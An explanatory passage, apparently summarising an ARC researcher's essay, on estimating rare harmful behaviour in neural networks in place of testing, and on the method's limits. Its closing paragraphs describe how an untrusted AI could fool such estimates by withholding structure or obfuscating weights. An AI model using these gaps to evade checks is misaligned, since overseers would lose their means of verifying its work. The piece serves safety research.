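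*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at ARC, explains how this differs from testing. A tester assumes that untried cases resemble the tried ones, an assumption ARC's estimators never use. Suppose we want to know whether numbers below 2^30 (about a billion) more often have an even or an odd count of prime factors. We score each number +1 for even and −1 for odd, try a thousand numbers, and get a total of +40. A tester would estimate the average score as 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's method starts from the presumption that the scores are balanced and unrelated, so the thousand results don't change the expected total of zero for the remaining numbers, and the estimated average is 40/2^30, which is almost zero.

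The same reasoning can estimate the probability of events too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a model does harm only when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. With no known link between them, the estimate is one in a trillion. But if training has linked them so that they always occur together, the true rate is one in a million. ARC answers that such a coincidence must have a structural reason, which someone can find and add to the calculation.

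ARC's best result is a method for simple networks with random weights. It estimates a network's average output more efficiently than running the network on samples, by calculating how averages, spreads and finer statistics change from layer to layer. Trained networks are not random, and the researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single substantial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of good and bad outputs, so people would still have to write a specification.

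An estimate of this kind also gives less protection against an untrusted AI than a proof does. A valid proof stays valid whatever the AI has left out. But if the AI doesn't disclose the link between the two conditions, the estimate will be a million times too low and no checker will detect the error.

The structure of a finished network may also be hard to recover. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly tell which of several equally long programs with the same behaviour it came from. The researcher warns that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, the standard ways of analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch a network throughout training and record its structure as it forms. People who accept a finished network from an AI would have no such record unless they had made the AI train it where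 they could watch.
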